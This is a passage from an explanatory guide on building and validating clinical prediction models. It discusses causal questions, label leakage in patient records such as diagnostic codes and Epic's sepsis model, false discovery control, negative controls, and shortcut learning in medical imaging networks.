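Counting chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of health, because the count includes only conditions a doctor has diagnosed. Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year against 4.9), so the count may omit some of their illnesses and understate the real gap in health. The blood tests and blood pressure readings are a partial check, because they don't depend on a diagnosis but still require a visit.

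### Does a predictor have to be causal?

Some analysts hold that a forecast needs only correlations that last. Others reply that any forecast that changes a patient's treatment raises a causal question, which cannot be answered by measuring the forecast's accuracy.

Jon Kleinberg and three colleagues, including Obermeyer, made the case for forecasting in a 2015 paper on what they called prediction policy problems. In their example, someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain, because the umbrella doesn't affect the weather and is clearly useful in rain. An aching knee would do as a predictor if it were reliable enough. Planning next month's nursing shifts and forecasting deaths for the insurer are both problems of this kind.

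Choosing patients for a care programme is harder. The hospital wants to find the people the programme would help most, which Obermeyer's team calls "a challenging causal inference problem". Health systems forecast need instead, assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit the most. If some patients are too ill for extra appointments to help, a hospital that forecast need perfectly would still choose patients who would not benefit.

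Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, make the causal argument with an imagined clinic that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, the clinic decides to treat only those likely to live longest, and it predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the clinic stops treating them, even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

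Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of these survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive with treatment and 30% without. If the new policy withholds treatment from patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more in every 100 of them die within six months. The gap in survival between the groups grows from 10 percentage points to 30, which raises the model's AUC from 0.55 to 0.65. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

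Van Amsterdam's team proved a general version for a simple setting, with one yes-or-no predictor and a past policy of treating either everyone or no one. If a clinic uses the model to reserve a treatment for patients with a good forecast, and the treatment harms neither group, the AUC cannot fall after the model is introduced. A rise in the AUC means that using the model harmed patients if the clinic used to treat everyone, but helped them if it used to treat no one.

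Calibration is no more reliable as a guide. In the radiotherapy example, it would reveal a problem, because the model predicted 50% survival for patients of whom only 30% survived. But a helpful model can also look miscalibrated. If doctors give cholesterol drugs to patients with a predicted 20% risk of a heart attack, and only 15% then have one, the prediction looks too high because the drugs worked. The team also proved that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions, because it has changed nothing.

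The two sides are right about different parts of the decision, which a simple formula separates:

benefit of treatment = risk without treatment − risk with treatment

The predictors of a patient's risk with or without treatment need not be causes of the outcome. Nicotine-stained fingers, for example, can help estimate either risk. But the difference between the two risks is a causal quantity. Ordinary records don't provide it, because they show only the risk under whatever treatment similar patients happened to receive.

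Trials can sometimes show how benefit depends on risk. If they show that a drug prevents a quarter of heart attacks at every level of risk, it lowers a 20% risk by 5 percentage points and a 4% risk by 1 point. Ranking patients by risk then also ranks them by benefit, provided that the predicted risks are risks without the drug. There was no such rule for pneumonia, and the patients with asthma had a low recorded risk because they benefited so much from treatment.

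Without such a rule, the analyst has to estimate each patient's risk under each available treatment. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) call this *prediction under interventions* in *The risks of risk assessment*, a paper on the "causal blind spots" of models that guide treatment. It requires data on who received which treatment, and an assumption that the records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome. A trial of the model itself avoids that assumption. Randomly sending pneumonia patients home would be unethical, so Cooper's team proposed in 1997 to randomise the doctors instead. Some doctors would see the model's predictions and others would not, and the researchers would compare their patients' outcomes.

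### Questions to answer in writing before modelling

Developers should settle what the prediction is for and what the label measures before they train a model, because a bad choice of label will not show up in test scores. Obermeyer's three models, each trained on a different label, all predicted one another's labels reasonably well.

- *Who acts on the score?* Developers often count on doctors to catch a model's mistakes. In Obermeyer's hospital, 19.2% of the patients who joined the programme were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 29.2%. The doctors had corrected very little.
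- *What will they do?* "Identify high-risk patients" is not an action. "Admit to hospital instead of prescribing antibiotics at home" is one, and it names both treatments that the analyst has to compare.
- *What happens to patients who are not selected?* A patient whom the care programme passes over keeps their ordinary care. A pneumonia patient wrongly called low risk loses a hospital bed, which is why Ambrosino's team gave that error so much more weight. If places are scarce, selecting one patient also means turning another away, and a later section discusses whether that is fair.
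- *Who recorded the label, and why?* Insurers record costs in order to pay bills. The company that collected the first pneumonia dataset wanted to compare death rates between hospitals, and the researchers counted every patient who left hospital alive as a survivor. Someone who died at home the next day would be a success in these data, although deaths at home were what the project most needed to predict.
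- *Is past treatment built into the label?* Treatment can prevent the outcome, as it probably did for patients with asthma. It can also be the outcome. The 2005 pneumonia study predicted "dire outcomes", which included admission to intensive care for certain emergencies, and 27 of the 79 dire outcomes in its test data were due to that alone. If doctors send patients with asthma to intensive care more readily, this label could make asthma look more dangerous, while the death label made it look protective. An analyst who cannot tell how treatment shaped the label can still use the model to forecast bed numbers, but should not let it decide who gets a bed.

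## Test predictors taken from patient records

An electronic patient record is a list of dated entries, such as diagnoses, blood results, prescriptions and nurses' measurements. Before using an entry as a predictor, an analyst should check when it was recorded, whether it reflects the patient's body or a clinician's decision, and whether its link to the outcome could be due to chance. Negative controls and a review by clinicians can then catch some of the spurious links that these checks miss. Timing comes first because an entry made after the outcome would pass most of the other checks. Its link to the outcome is strong, appears in every hospital and makes medical sense.

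### Entries that come too late

*Leakage* means that the training data contain information that nobody will have when the model makes its prediction. Diagnosis codes are a common source. American hospitals give each stay a list of codes from the International Classification of Diseases, mainly for billing, and finalise the list after the patient has left. If someone arrives with stomach pain and dies a week later, the codes may include appendicitis, septic shock and cardiac arrest, although on the first day the doctors knew only about the pain.

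In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how much diagnostic codes can inflate a model's apparent performance. They took 422,534 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from a Boston hospital, and trained three models to predict death in hospital from the codes alone. The AUCs were between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that also used the rest of the record. The codes with the largest odds ratios included cardiac arrest (220), brain death (113) and palliative care (98), and predicting death from a diagnosis of brain death is of no use to a doctor.

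The MIMIC documentation warns against using the codes in this way, but Ramadan and colleagues found them among the inputs in 37 of 92 widely cited studies that used MIMIC data to predict an outcome of the same stay.

To avoid leakage, the analyst fixes the moment of prediction in advance and then checks whether each variable was in the system by then. Timestamps can mislead, because a blood result may carry the time when a nurse took the sample, hours before anyone could read the result. Ramadan's team recommends using the storage time, when the record system saved the entry. The "present on admission" flag that hospitals attach to some diagnoses does not solve the problem, because coders add it after they have assigned the codes. Diagnoses from earlier stays are safer, unless someone has since edited them in a billing dispute.

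Leakage is harder to spot when an entry is recorded before the prediction is made but exists only because a doctor already suspects the outcome. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, is the best-documented case. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of patient record software, sells a model that scores every inpatient's risk of sepsis every 20 minutes. The first version's inputs included antibiotics, which doctors give to patients they think have sepsis.

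In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested that version on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 4.9% of the stays. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a doctor had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test for poor oxygen supply) before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis. The team therefore measured the model's performance using three different cutoff points, counting only the predictions made before each one.

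| Predictions counted | AUC | Sepsis cases that the model flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first of those orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, a flagged patient was about as likely to have sepsis as any other inpatient. Performance depended most on blood cultures, which doctors order when they strongly suspect sepsis. The AUC was 0.53 for predictions made before the culture order and 0.61 for those made before fluids.

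Not all of the fall is due to leakage. Predicting earlier is harder, and the records held a median of 22 orders at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when patients met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic data and past visits, without any orders. Its AUC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15 over the same interval. The difference of 0.06 is a better, though rough, estimate of how much Epic's model relied on doctors' suspicions. The scoring method may also have lowered the last figure. The team used the highest score from each stay, and patients without sepsis typically stayed for days, which gave them more chances of a high score than patients who developed sepsis within hours.

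Epic replied in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) that other organisations had studied the model in different workflows and published evidence that it helped patients. An alert after the first blood test could help if it made a doctor start antibiotics sooner. There was little sign of this in the Michigan data, where the AUC for predictions made before the first order for antibiotics or fluids was 0.55.

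STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported that Epic was reducing the model's reliance on antibiotic orders and advising hospitals to train it on their own data. The second version came out in November 2022. Its inputs still include medication and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 stays at four health systems and reports an AUC between 0.82 and 0.92 for the second version, with many false alerts. Those figures are comparable with the first version's 0.47 only if they also leave out predictions made after the first order, because the choice of cut-off time alone moved the first version's AUC from 0.87 to 0.47 on the same patients.

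### The order and the hour of a test

Removing the late entries still leaves many care-process variables in the record. A doctor who orders a blood test has examined the patient and is worried about something. The order may therefore predict the outcome even if the result is normal.

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, studied how well 272 common laboratory tests predicted whether patients would be alive three years later, using the records of all 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals in one year. For 233 of the tests (86%), merely having had the test was associated with survival after adjustment for age, sex and race. Patients who had the test were more likely to die in 211 of these cases and less likely in the other 22, which included cholesterol tests and others that doctors order at routine check-ups.

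The team then compared how well a test's result and its timing predicted survival. Timing meant the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test of the same kind. For 174 tests, the result, the timing or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the result did in 118 of them (68%).

The white blood cell count, a standard sign of infection, shows why. Three-year survival was 85.4% among patients with a normal count at 4 am, compared with 91.4% among those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm and 93.0% among those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm. Doctors rarely order blood tests at 4 am unless a patient is very ill. The difference was even larger when patients were also grouped by the time since their previous test. Survival was 78.9% among patients with a normal count less than a day after another count, compared with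 95.3% among those with a high count and no other test in the past year.

Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models simple by including only one type of test at a time. In a full model that also contained diagnoses and prescriptions, the hour would probably add less. Some of the signal may also be biological, because certain blood values rise and fall over the day. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes the opposite mistake. Researchers first attributed a daily rhythm in the blood sugar of critically ill patients to the body clock, but later found that at least part of it arose because staff took more samples from sicker patients.

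Whether to keep such a signal depends on who will use the prediction. The hour of a test can help a hospital forecast how many beds it will need. An alarm that warns a doctor about a patient should not rely on that doctor's own test order. The same alarm might still help an emergency team that covers many wards and hasn't seen the order.

The predictor also has to remain valid when hospital routines change. If a hospital starts drawing every inpatient's blood at 4 am, a model trained on the old routine will give healthy patients high risk scores. Agniel's team warns that a model built on such variables might work only at the two hospitals in the study and would need regular updating. Such a model can also be unfair to patients who have trouble getting to a doctor, because it may score them as healthier than they are when they have fewer tests.

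Analysts can decide whether to keep the care-process variables by training the model with and without them and comparing the two versions on predictions made before any sign of clinical suspicion. If the version without them does as well, the analyst can drop them. If it does worse, someone has to judge whether the hospital's routines are stable enough to justify keeping them.

### Chance findings

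Thousands of candidates may remain, and some will correlate with the outcome by chance. Suppose an analyst tests 2,000 of them, of which 200 are truly associated with the outcome. Each test has 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of detecting a true association. The analyst accepts every candidate with a *p-value* below 0.05. (The p-value is the probability of an association at least this strong if the candidate and the outcome were unrelated.)

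The tests detect 160 of the 200 true associations. They also flag 5% of the 1,800 unrelated candidates, or 90. Of the 250 findings, 36% are therefore false.

In 1995, the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published a procedure that limits this share, which they called the *false discovery rate*. The analyst chooses a tolerable share q, such as 5%, and sorts the p-values of all m tests from smallest to largest. Each one has its own limit, which rises with its rank k:

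limit = q × k / m

The analyst looks for the last p-value on the list that is within its limit, then accepts that one and all those before it. With ten candidates and q = 5%, the calculation might look like this:

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 | No |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.015 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.025 | No |
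| 6 to 10 | above 0.2 | 0.030 to 0.050 | No |

The fourth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the analyst accepts the first four candidates, including the second, whose p-value exceeded its own limit. With the older Bonferroni correction, which Agniel's team used, the analyst would divide 0.05 by the number of tests and accept only the first candidate. This correction is designed to prevent even one false finding, so it misses more true ones.

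The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds on average over many studies, so the share of false discoveries in a single study can be higher. It also requires the tests to be independent or related in certain harmless ways, and m must include every analysis that anyone tried.

Repeating the tests in a second hospital is another way to remove chance findings. The next table shows the results of both methods for the 2,000 candidates. The last row assumes that the 200 true associations are equally strong.

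| Method | True findings | False findings | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| p below 0.05 in one hospital | 160 | 90 | 36% |
| p below 0.05 in both hospitals | 128 | 4.5 | 3.4% |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% in one hospital | about 78 | about 4 | 4.5% |

Both methods remove most of the false findings, but repeating the tests keeps more of the true ones, largely because it uses data from two hospitals. If the analyst also requires the association to point in the same direction both times, this halves the remaining false findings, to about two.

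Replication removes most chance findings because an unrelated candidate that passed by chance in the first hospital has only a 5% chance of passing in the second. An artefact that both hospitals share can still replicate. If doctors in both places order blood cultures when they suspect sepsis, the order will predict sepsis in both. Suppose that 50 of the 200 "true" associations are such artefacts. They pass each round at the same 80% rate as the others, so 32 of them survive. Together with the 4.5 chance findings, they make up about 28% of the final list, compared with 3.4% for the chance findings alone.

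The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can't detect codes that leak the outcome. Ramadan and colleagues applied it to their leaking codes, and all twenty of the codes with the largest odds ratios passed. The association between a cardiac arrest code and death is real, but the code is recorded too late to help predict death. Using data from many hospitals doesn't necessarily remove a misleading association either, since the one between asthma and survival came from the records of 78 hospitals. A second hospital is a stronger test if it differs from the first in the practice that the analyst suspects of producing the association, such as the threshold for treatment or the hour at which routine blood samples are taken.

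### Negative controls

A *negative control outcome* is an outcome that the suspected bias would affect but the predictor cannot affect through the supposed mechanism. If the predictor seems to affect it anyway, the bias is probably present.

Older people who had a flu vaccination were much less likely to die during the flu season than those who did not, and many researchers credited the vaccine. In a well-known 2006 study, Lisa Jackson and colleagues followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over and also compared deaths in the weeks before each flu season, when a flu vaccine has almost nothing to prevent. Vaccinated people had 0.56 times the risk of death of unvaccinated people during the season, and 0.39 times the risk before it. The apparent benefit was largest when the vaccine could not yet work, so the vaccinated group must have been healthier from the start, since people close to death often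 don't go for a flu jab.

A negative control can reveal a bias without measuring it exactly. Dividing 0.56 by 0.39 gives about 1.4, which would imply the vaccine raised the risk of death by 40%, but this assumes the bias stays the same all winter. In the same study, the ratio after the season was 0.74, which suggests the bias fades as the frailest unvaccinated people die.

An analyst can test any suspicious predictor in a similar way. If a blood marker that seems to predict heart attacks predicts accidental injuries equally well, it probably reflects general frailty or frequent visits to the doctor. Hill's beer and beans were negative controls for knee X-rays. Another version of the test uses a predictor that cannot carry information about the body, such as the last digit of the patient's record number. If that digit predicts the outcome, something went wrong when the team assembled the data.

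The control outcome is difficult to choose. Injuries, for example, are not entirely unrelated to a heart marker, because heart disease can cause fainting and therefore falls. The control also has to share the suspected bias and occur often enough, because finding no association in thirty injuries proves little. An association with the control doesn't always rule a predictor out. Vaccination can help to forecast deaths because vaccinated people tend to be healthier.

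### Jumps at round numbers

Clinicians then examine what the model has learned about each remaining predictor. This is easiest with readable curves like those Caruana's team fitted to the pneumonia data.

In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) searched such curves for signs of treatment. Doctors often start a treatment when a measurement passes a round number. Suppose the risk of death without treatment rises smoothly with some blood value and reaches 15% at 4. Doctors treat everyone above 4, and the treatment halves their risk. Then 15% of patients just below 4 die, compared with 7.5% of those just above it. A model trained on their records will correctly predict that a patient at 4.1 is safer than one at 3.9, but, as with asthma, the difference is due only to the treatment.

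If doctors follow the threshold strictly, the risk curve jumps, and if they follow it loosely, risk peaks near the threshold and then declines. The team wrote a program that looks for both shapes. To find jumps, it checks whether the learned curve fits the data better than the same curve with a straight slope in place of the step. To find peaks, it looks for rising curves that begin to fall. It ignores valleys, because most blood values have a healthy range in the middle. Curves can also jump where there are few patients, so the team refitted the model on 100 random resamples of the patients to see which shapes persisted.

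Several of the patterns persisted for decades. In three versions of the MIMIC database, which together cover about thirty years of intensive care at one hospital, the risk of death rose as blood sodium climbed above 145 units, the top of the healthy range, then began to fall at 150. Patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. Treatment records in the newest version showed that staff gave more water and electrolytes at these levels. Other patterns faded as care changed. Jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 in older data later smoothed out, but the jump at 80 remained.

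A jump in outcomes at a cut-off for treatment can be useful evidence about the treatment. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains *regression discontinuity*, which compares people just above and just below a cut-off. One of its examples is a study of HIV patients who qualified for antiretroviral drugs if their count of a certain immune cell was below 200. Patients with counts of 199 and 201 are almost the same, so a difference in their death rates is probably due to the drugs, as long as nothing else changes at 200.

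A gradual peak is weaker evidence because the patients on either side of it may differ. In the newest MIMIC data, the risk of death was highest at moderately raised levels of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, and lower at very high levels. Lengerich and colleagues point out that the use of continuous dialysis rises sharply at 3 and 6 mg/dL and suggest that more patients with moderate levels might benefit from it. But many people with very high creatinine have had kidney failure for years and get regular dialysis, whereas someone with a moderate level may have kidneys that are failing because the whole body is failing. The curve alone can't separate these explanations. Either way, an analyst should not let the model treat very high creatinine as a sign of safety.

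### How reliable is the clinicians' judgement?

Farzaneh, Williamson and colleagues (2021), in *A hierarchical expert-guided machine learning framework for clinical decision support systems*, made clinical review a formal step. They wanted to predict which of 831 patients with moderate or severe brain injuries would be dead or severely disabled six months later, using 62 variables available on admission. They trained 1,000 models on random resamples of the patients and kept the 21 variables whose contribution to the predicted risk consistently rose or consistently fell as the variable's value increased. A physician specialising in neurology and intensive care then reviewed the 21 and objected to three. The model predicted better outcomes for patients with an active drug or alcohol problem, a gastrointestinal disease or a low platelet count (platelets help blood to clot).

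| Variables in the model | AUC on training data | AUC on test data |
|---|---|---|
| All 62 | 0.937 | 0.809 |
| 21 consistent ones | 0.908 | 0.805 |
| 18 after the physician's review | 0.891 | 0.809 |

The team dropped 44 variables with almost no loss of performance on the test data. However, the test set had only about 208 patients, which gives an AUC a margin of error of roughly ±0.06, so the team could have missed a modest loss. The team also had no data from outside the trial that supplied the patients.

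The statistical filter may have rejected some good predictors. Creatinine, potassium and white cell count were among the largest contributors to the first model but failed the test for consistency. Potassium and white cell count are dangerous when very low or very high, so their contribution to risk should fall and then rise as their values increase. A filter that tests for a steady trend can reject such a variable even if the model has learned it correctly.

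The physician's three objections are also hard to assess. Farzaneh and colleagues found that patients with drug or alcohol problems were younger and had somewhat milder head injuries, which might explain why they seemed to do better. But the model already included age, so substance abuse should not have been needed as a proxy for it. Substance abuse lowered the predicted risk by only 1.4 percentage points on average. The team found no explanation for the other two variables but removed them anyway. Those two associations may have been chance patterns in this group of patients, signs of more aggressive treatment, or real discoveries.

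Statistical rankings of which patterns matter often differ from clinicians' judgements. In *Feature engineering with clinical expert knowledge*, Roe, Jawa and colleagues (2020) studied intensive care patients with asthma. They paired treatments with the changes in laboratory values that followed, and ranked the pairs by how strongly they were associated with death. Three clinicians on the team separately chose the pairs that made clinical sense. The top-ranked pairs matched their choices only to a low or moderate degree. The team concluded that the ranking could not replace clinical input, but the mismatch alone doesn't show whether the ranking or the clinicians were right. Using only the laboratory tests from the clinicians' chosen pairs made little difference to the accuracy of the predictions.

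Experts question a curve when it surprises them, so they miss artefacts that fit their expectations. No physician would object to cardiac arrest as a predictor of death, but its code was among the worst leaks in Ramadan's study. Nobody would question a blood pressure reading on medical grounds either, but vital signs can also reveal a patient's race, which requires a separate test.

Experts can also dismiss a surprising finding that is true. For decades, most doctors attributed stomach ulcers to stress and acid, and many dismissed the evidence that a bacterium causes most of them. Clinicians can also think of a reason for almost any pattern a model finds. In Ramadan and colleagues' study, one model relied heavily on a code for a scratched cornea. The team suggested that when doctors bother to record a scratch, the patient is probably stable, which may be right, but nobody tested it.

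Three precautions make the review more informative. Clinicians can write down which way they expect each curve to go before they see it. Two or more clinicians can review the curves separately, so that the analyst can measure how often they agree. The analyst can also add a few curves turned upside down, without telling the reviewers, and count how many they catch.

An explanation should also predict something that the analyst can check. If treatment causes a dip in risk at a sodium level of 150, treatment should increase at about that level, and Lengerich's team found that it did. If a low platelet count seems protective because doctors treat those patients more aggressively, the treatment records should show it. When no explanation passes such a test, the cautious choice is to leave the predictor out of decisions about care but list it for testing in other hospitals, which could confirm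 a real discovery.

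## Test what image models rely on

Clinicians can read through the predictors in a patient record and object to any of them. They can't do this with an X-ray, because a neural network receives only pixels and learns its own features from them. The analyst has to run experiments to find out which features affect the predictions. Three failures with chest X-rays show what these experiments need to detect.

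### Three failures with chest X-rays

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on X-rays from two American hospitals, the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai. It had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The Indiana set held only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the true figure there could lie anywhere between about 0.75 and 0.89. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the NIH. A second network, trained to identify the hospital instead of the disease, was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each hospital.

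To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was the cause, the team drew new training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate at 5%. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new X-rays from the training hospitals. When it was 9% at one and 1% at the other, the network's AUC rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana.

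A radiologist reviewed the collapsed lungs that a neural network had missed and noticed that many had no chest drain. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) then scored the two groups separately in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall figure mostly reflected the cases with drains because they made up 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set.

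Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups published networks that detected the disease on X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a network from similar data. The 408 X-rays with COVID-19 came from scientific papers and websites, and those without it came from the NIH hospital, so any difference between the two sources matched the label perfectly. The network lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Using simpler networks did not help, and neither did counting a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. A network trained on the Spanish images, where both groups came from the same region, also did well on X-rays from the same source and badly on others.

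### Tumour biomarkers and tumour grade

In those three cases, much of the misleading information came from the hospital, its equipment or its treatment, but in cancer slides it can come from the tumour itself.

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by looking at thin, stained slices of tissue under a microscope. To choose a drug, oncologists often also need to know about a *biomarker*, such as a mutation in a certain gene, which usually takes a separate laboratory test to find. A neural network that could predict the biomarker from the slide would be faster and cheaper. *A systematic pan-cancer study on deep learning-based prediction of multi-omic biomarkers* found that half of its models reached an AUC of at least 0.644 and the best 5% exceeded 0.834.

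*Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images* (Dawood, Branson and colleagues, 2026) investigated what such models detect. The study analysed 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial (womb lining) cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026).

The team first measured how often each pair of biomarkers occurred together and found that the biomarkers in many pairs depend strongly on each other. Colorectal tumours with *microsatellite instability*, a sign that cells can no longer repair certain copying errors in their DNA, often also have a BRAF gene mutation. Other biomarkers rarely occur together. Many biomarkers also depend on the tumour's *grade*, a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the cells look, or on its total number of mutations.

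Tumour grade can inflate a model's AUC for predicting a mutation. In an invented example, 60 of 100 high-grade tumours have the mutation, compared with 10 of 100 low-grade ones. A model that detects only grade has an AUC of 0.77 for the mutation. Among the high-grade tumours alone, its AUC is 0.5, because it gives them all the same score. Its AUC is also 0.5 across all patients at a hospital where the mutation is equally common in both grades.

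Dawood's team therefore scored the models within groups of patients who had the same grade or the same status for a related biomarker. The figures below come from the team's replies to reviewers, which Nature Biomedical Engineering published in the paper's *Peer Review File*. TP53 is a gene that normally helps to prevent tumours.

| What the model predicted | Patients | AUC, all grades | AUC, one grade |
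|---|---|---|---|
| TP53 mutation | Breast cancer | 0.84 | about 0.73 |
| Oestrogen receptor | Breast cancer, white patients only | 0.85 | 0.66 (grade 1) |
| TP53 mutation | Endometrial cancer, same collection as the training data | 0.83 | 0.77 (high grade) |
| TP53 mutation | Endometrial cancer, second collection | 0.61 | 0.53 (high grade) |

For breast cancer, the team trained a separate model for each grade, so some of the drop may come from having fewer patients to train on. The endometrial rows do not have this problem because the team scored one model on different groups.

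An older type of model did even worse on endometrial cancer. Among high-grade tumours, its AUC for TP53 was 0.70 in the first collection and 0.36 in the second, so in the second it usually ranked tumours the wrong way round. The team attributes this to TP53 mutations being more frequent in high-grade tumours in the first collection and less frequent in the second. This cannot be the whole reason, since every tumour in the comparison was high-grade. Finer differences among high-grade tumours, another correlated feature or a small number of cases may have contributed.

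In response to reviewers, the team tested whether their choice of models or differences between patient populations explained the problem. Performance within subgroups still fell when they added TITAN, a large model already trained on 330,000 slides and their pathology reports, and when they tried predicting all the biomarkers at once. They also repeated the breast cancer analysis on 717 white patients and saw the same pattern.

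Hospitals already have the pathologist's grade, so for them the most relevant comparison is between the networks and grade alone. The University of Warwick's press release *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* reports that for certain predictions the networks scored just over 80%, compared with around 75% for grade alone. It calls these figures accuracies, but the study measured AUC, so they are probably AUCs of about 0.80 and 0.75.

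The networks seem to detect more than grade, because most of their AUCs within a grade are well above 0.5. Grade may also be a genuine sign of some mutations, because a mutation can make cells look more abnormal. But a network that mostly repeats the grade adds little to the pathologist's report, and one that confuses two biomarkers can lead to the wrong treatment. For example, microsatellite instability suggests immunotherapy, whereas the most common BRAF mutation suggests drugs that block the BRAF protein.

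Dawood and colleagues conclude that current models can help decide which patients to test first but cannot replace the molecular test. Even that role depends on the biomarker. A reviewer doubted that oncologists would accept 90% accuracy for the oestrogen receptor when a standard stain measures it directly.

### Predict the label without the image

Grade alone is one baseline that ignores the image. A more common such baseline uses *metadata*, the information stored with an image, such as the hospital, the scanner, the date and the patient's age. The analyst trains a simple model on the metadata and compares its AUC with the image model's on the same patients.

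Zech's team ranked the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH using only each hospital's pneumonia rate. This gave an AUC of 0.861, not far below the network's 0.931. About 91% of the X-rays with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of those without it came from the NIH, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank an X-ray with pneumonia above one without it in roughly 73% of pairs (0.91 × 0.80). Recognising the hospital does not help to rank two X-rays from the same hospital, and the network's AUC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH.

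The metadata baseline takes little effort and should come first, but it covers only recorded factors, and few datasets include whether a chest drain is visible. If the baseline's AUC is high, the network's own AUC is no evidence that it can read lungs. A high baseline doesn't prove that the network uses the metadata, though, since a network that used only the lungs could happen to reach the same AUC.

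A similar test works for multimodal models, which answer written questions about an image. The analyst removes the image or replaces it with another patient's and leaves the question unchanged. If the score hardly falls, the model was getting most of its answers from the text.

### Score the model within subgroups

Dividing the test set by a suspected shortcut removes most of the benefit a model gets from using it. Knowing which subgroups to examine is the hard part. Oakden-Rayner's team compared three ways of finding them.

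Experts can list the subgroups in advance and label the test images by subgroup. The team did this with a network that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994. It found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the subtle ones, where a radiologist would most want help. This method misses any subgroup the experts don't think of, and labelling takes a lot of time.

A radiologist can look through the model's errors instead, as happened with the chest drains. This takes less work, but the radiologist has to notice a pattern, which is difficult if the subgroup is rare.

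An algorithm can also sort the images into clusters using the network's internal features, so that a person can examine the clusters with the most errors. This method worked well for the collapsed lungs, where drains were visible in 17% of the cluster with many errors and 84% of the cluster with few. It found almost nothing on X-rays of bones and joints, although the network's AUC there ranged from 0.76 for degenerative disease to 0.98 for images with metal implants. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests why clustering can fail. Training tends to make networks discard variation irrelevant to the label, such as small differences in image quality, so their internal features may not separate the images that such differences affect.

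Many analysts use whatever groups are recorded, usually age, sex and race. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures don't always match those groups.

Small subgroups also give uncertain results. The hip study had only 38 subtle fractures, and the network found about 34 of them, so its true detection rate for them could be anywhere from about 75% to 97%. Dawood's team recommends permutation tests to check whether a difference between subgroups could be due to chance. In a simple version, the analyst randomly reassigns patients to subgroups thousands of times and counts how often a gap as large as the real one appears.

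Even a gap too large to be due to chance does not prove that the model uses a shortcut. Doctors often leave small lung collapses to heal without a drain, and these are harder to see. Some of the difference between 0.94 and 0.77 may therefore arise because the images without drains were more difficult.

### Test at another hospital, and look beyond the average

External validation catches shortcuts that work in only one place, even if nobody has guessed what they are. Zech's network and DeGrave's both failed it. But performance can also fall for other reasons. In Zech's study, people labelled the Indiana X-rays by hand, while software extracted the labels for the other two hospitals from radiologists' reports, so "pneumonia" may not have meant quite the same thing in each place.

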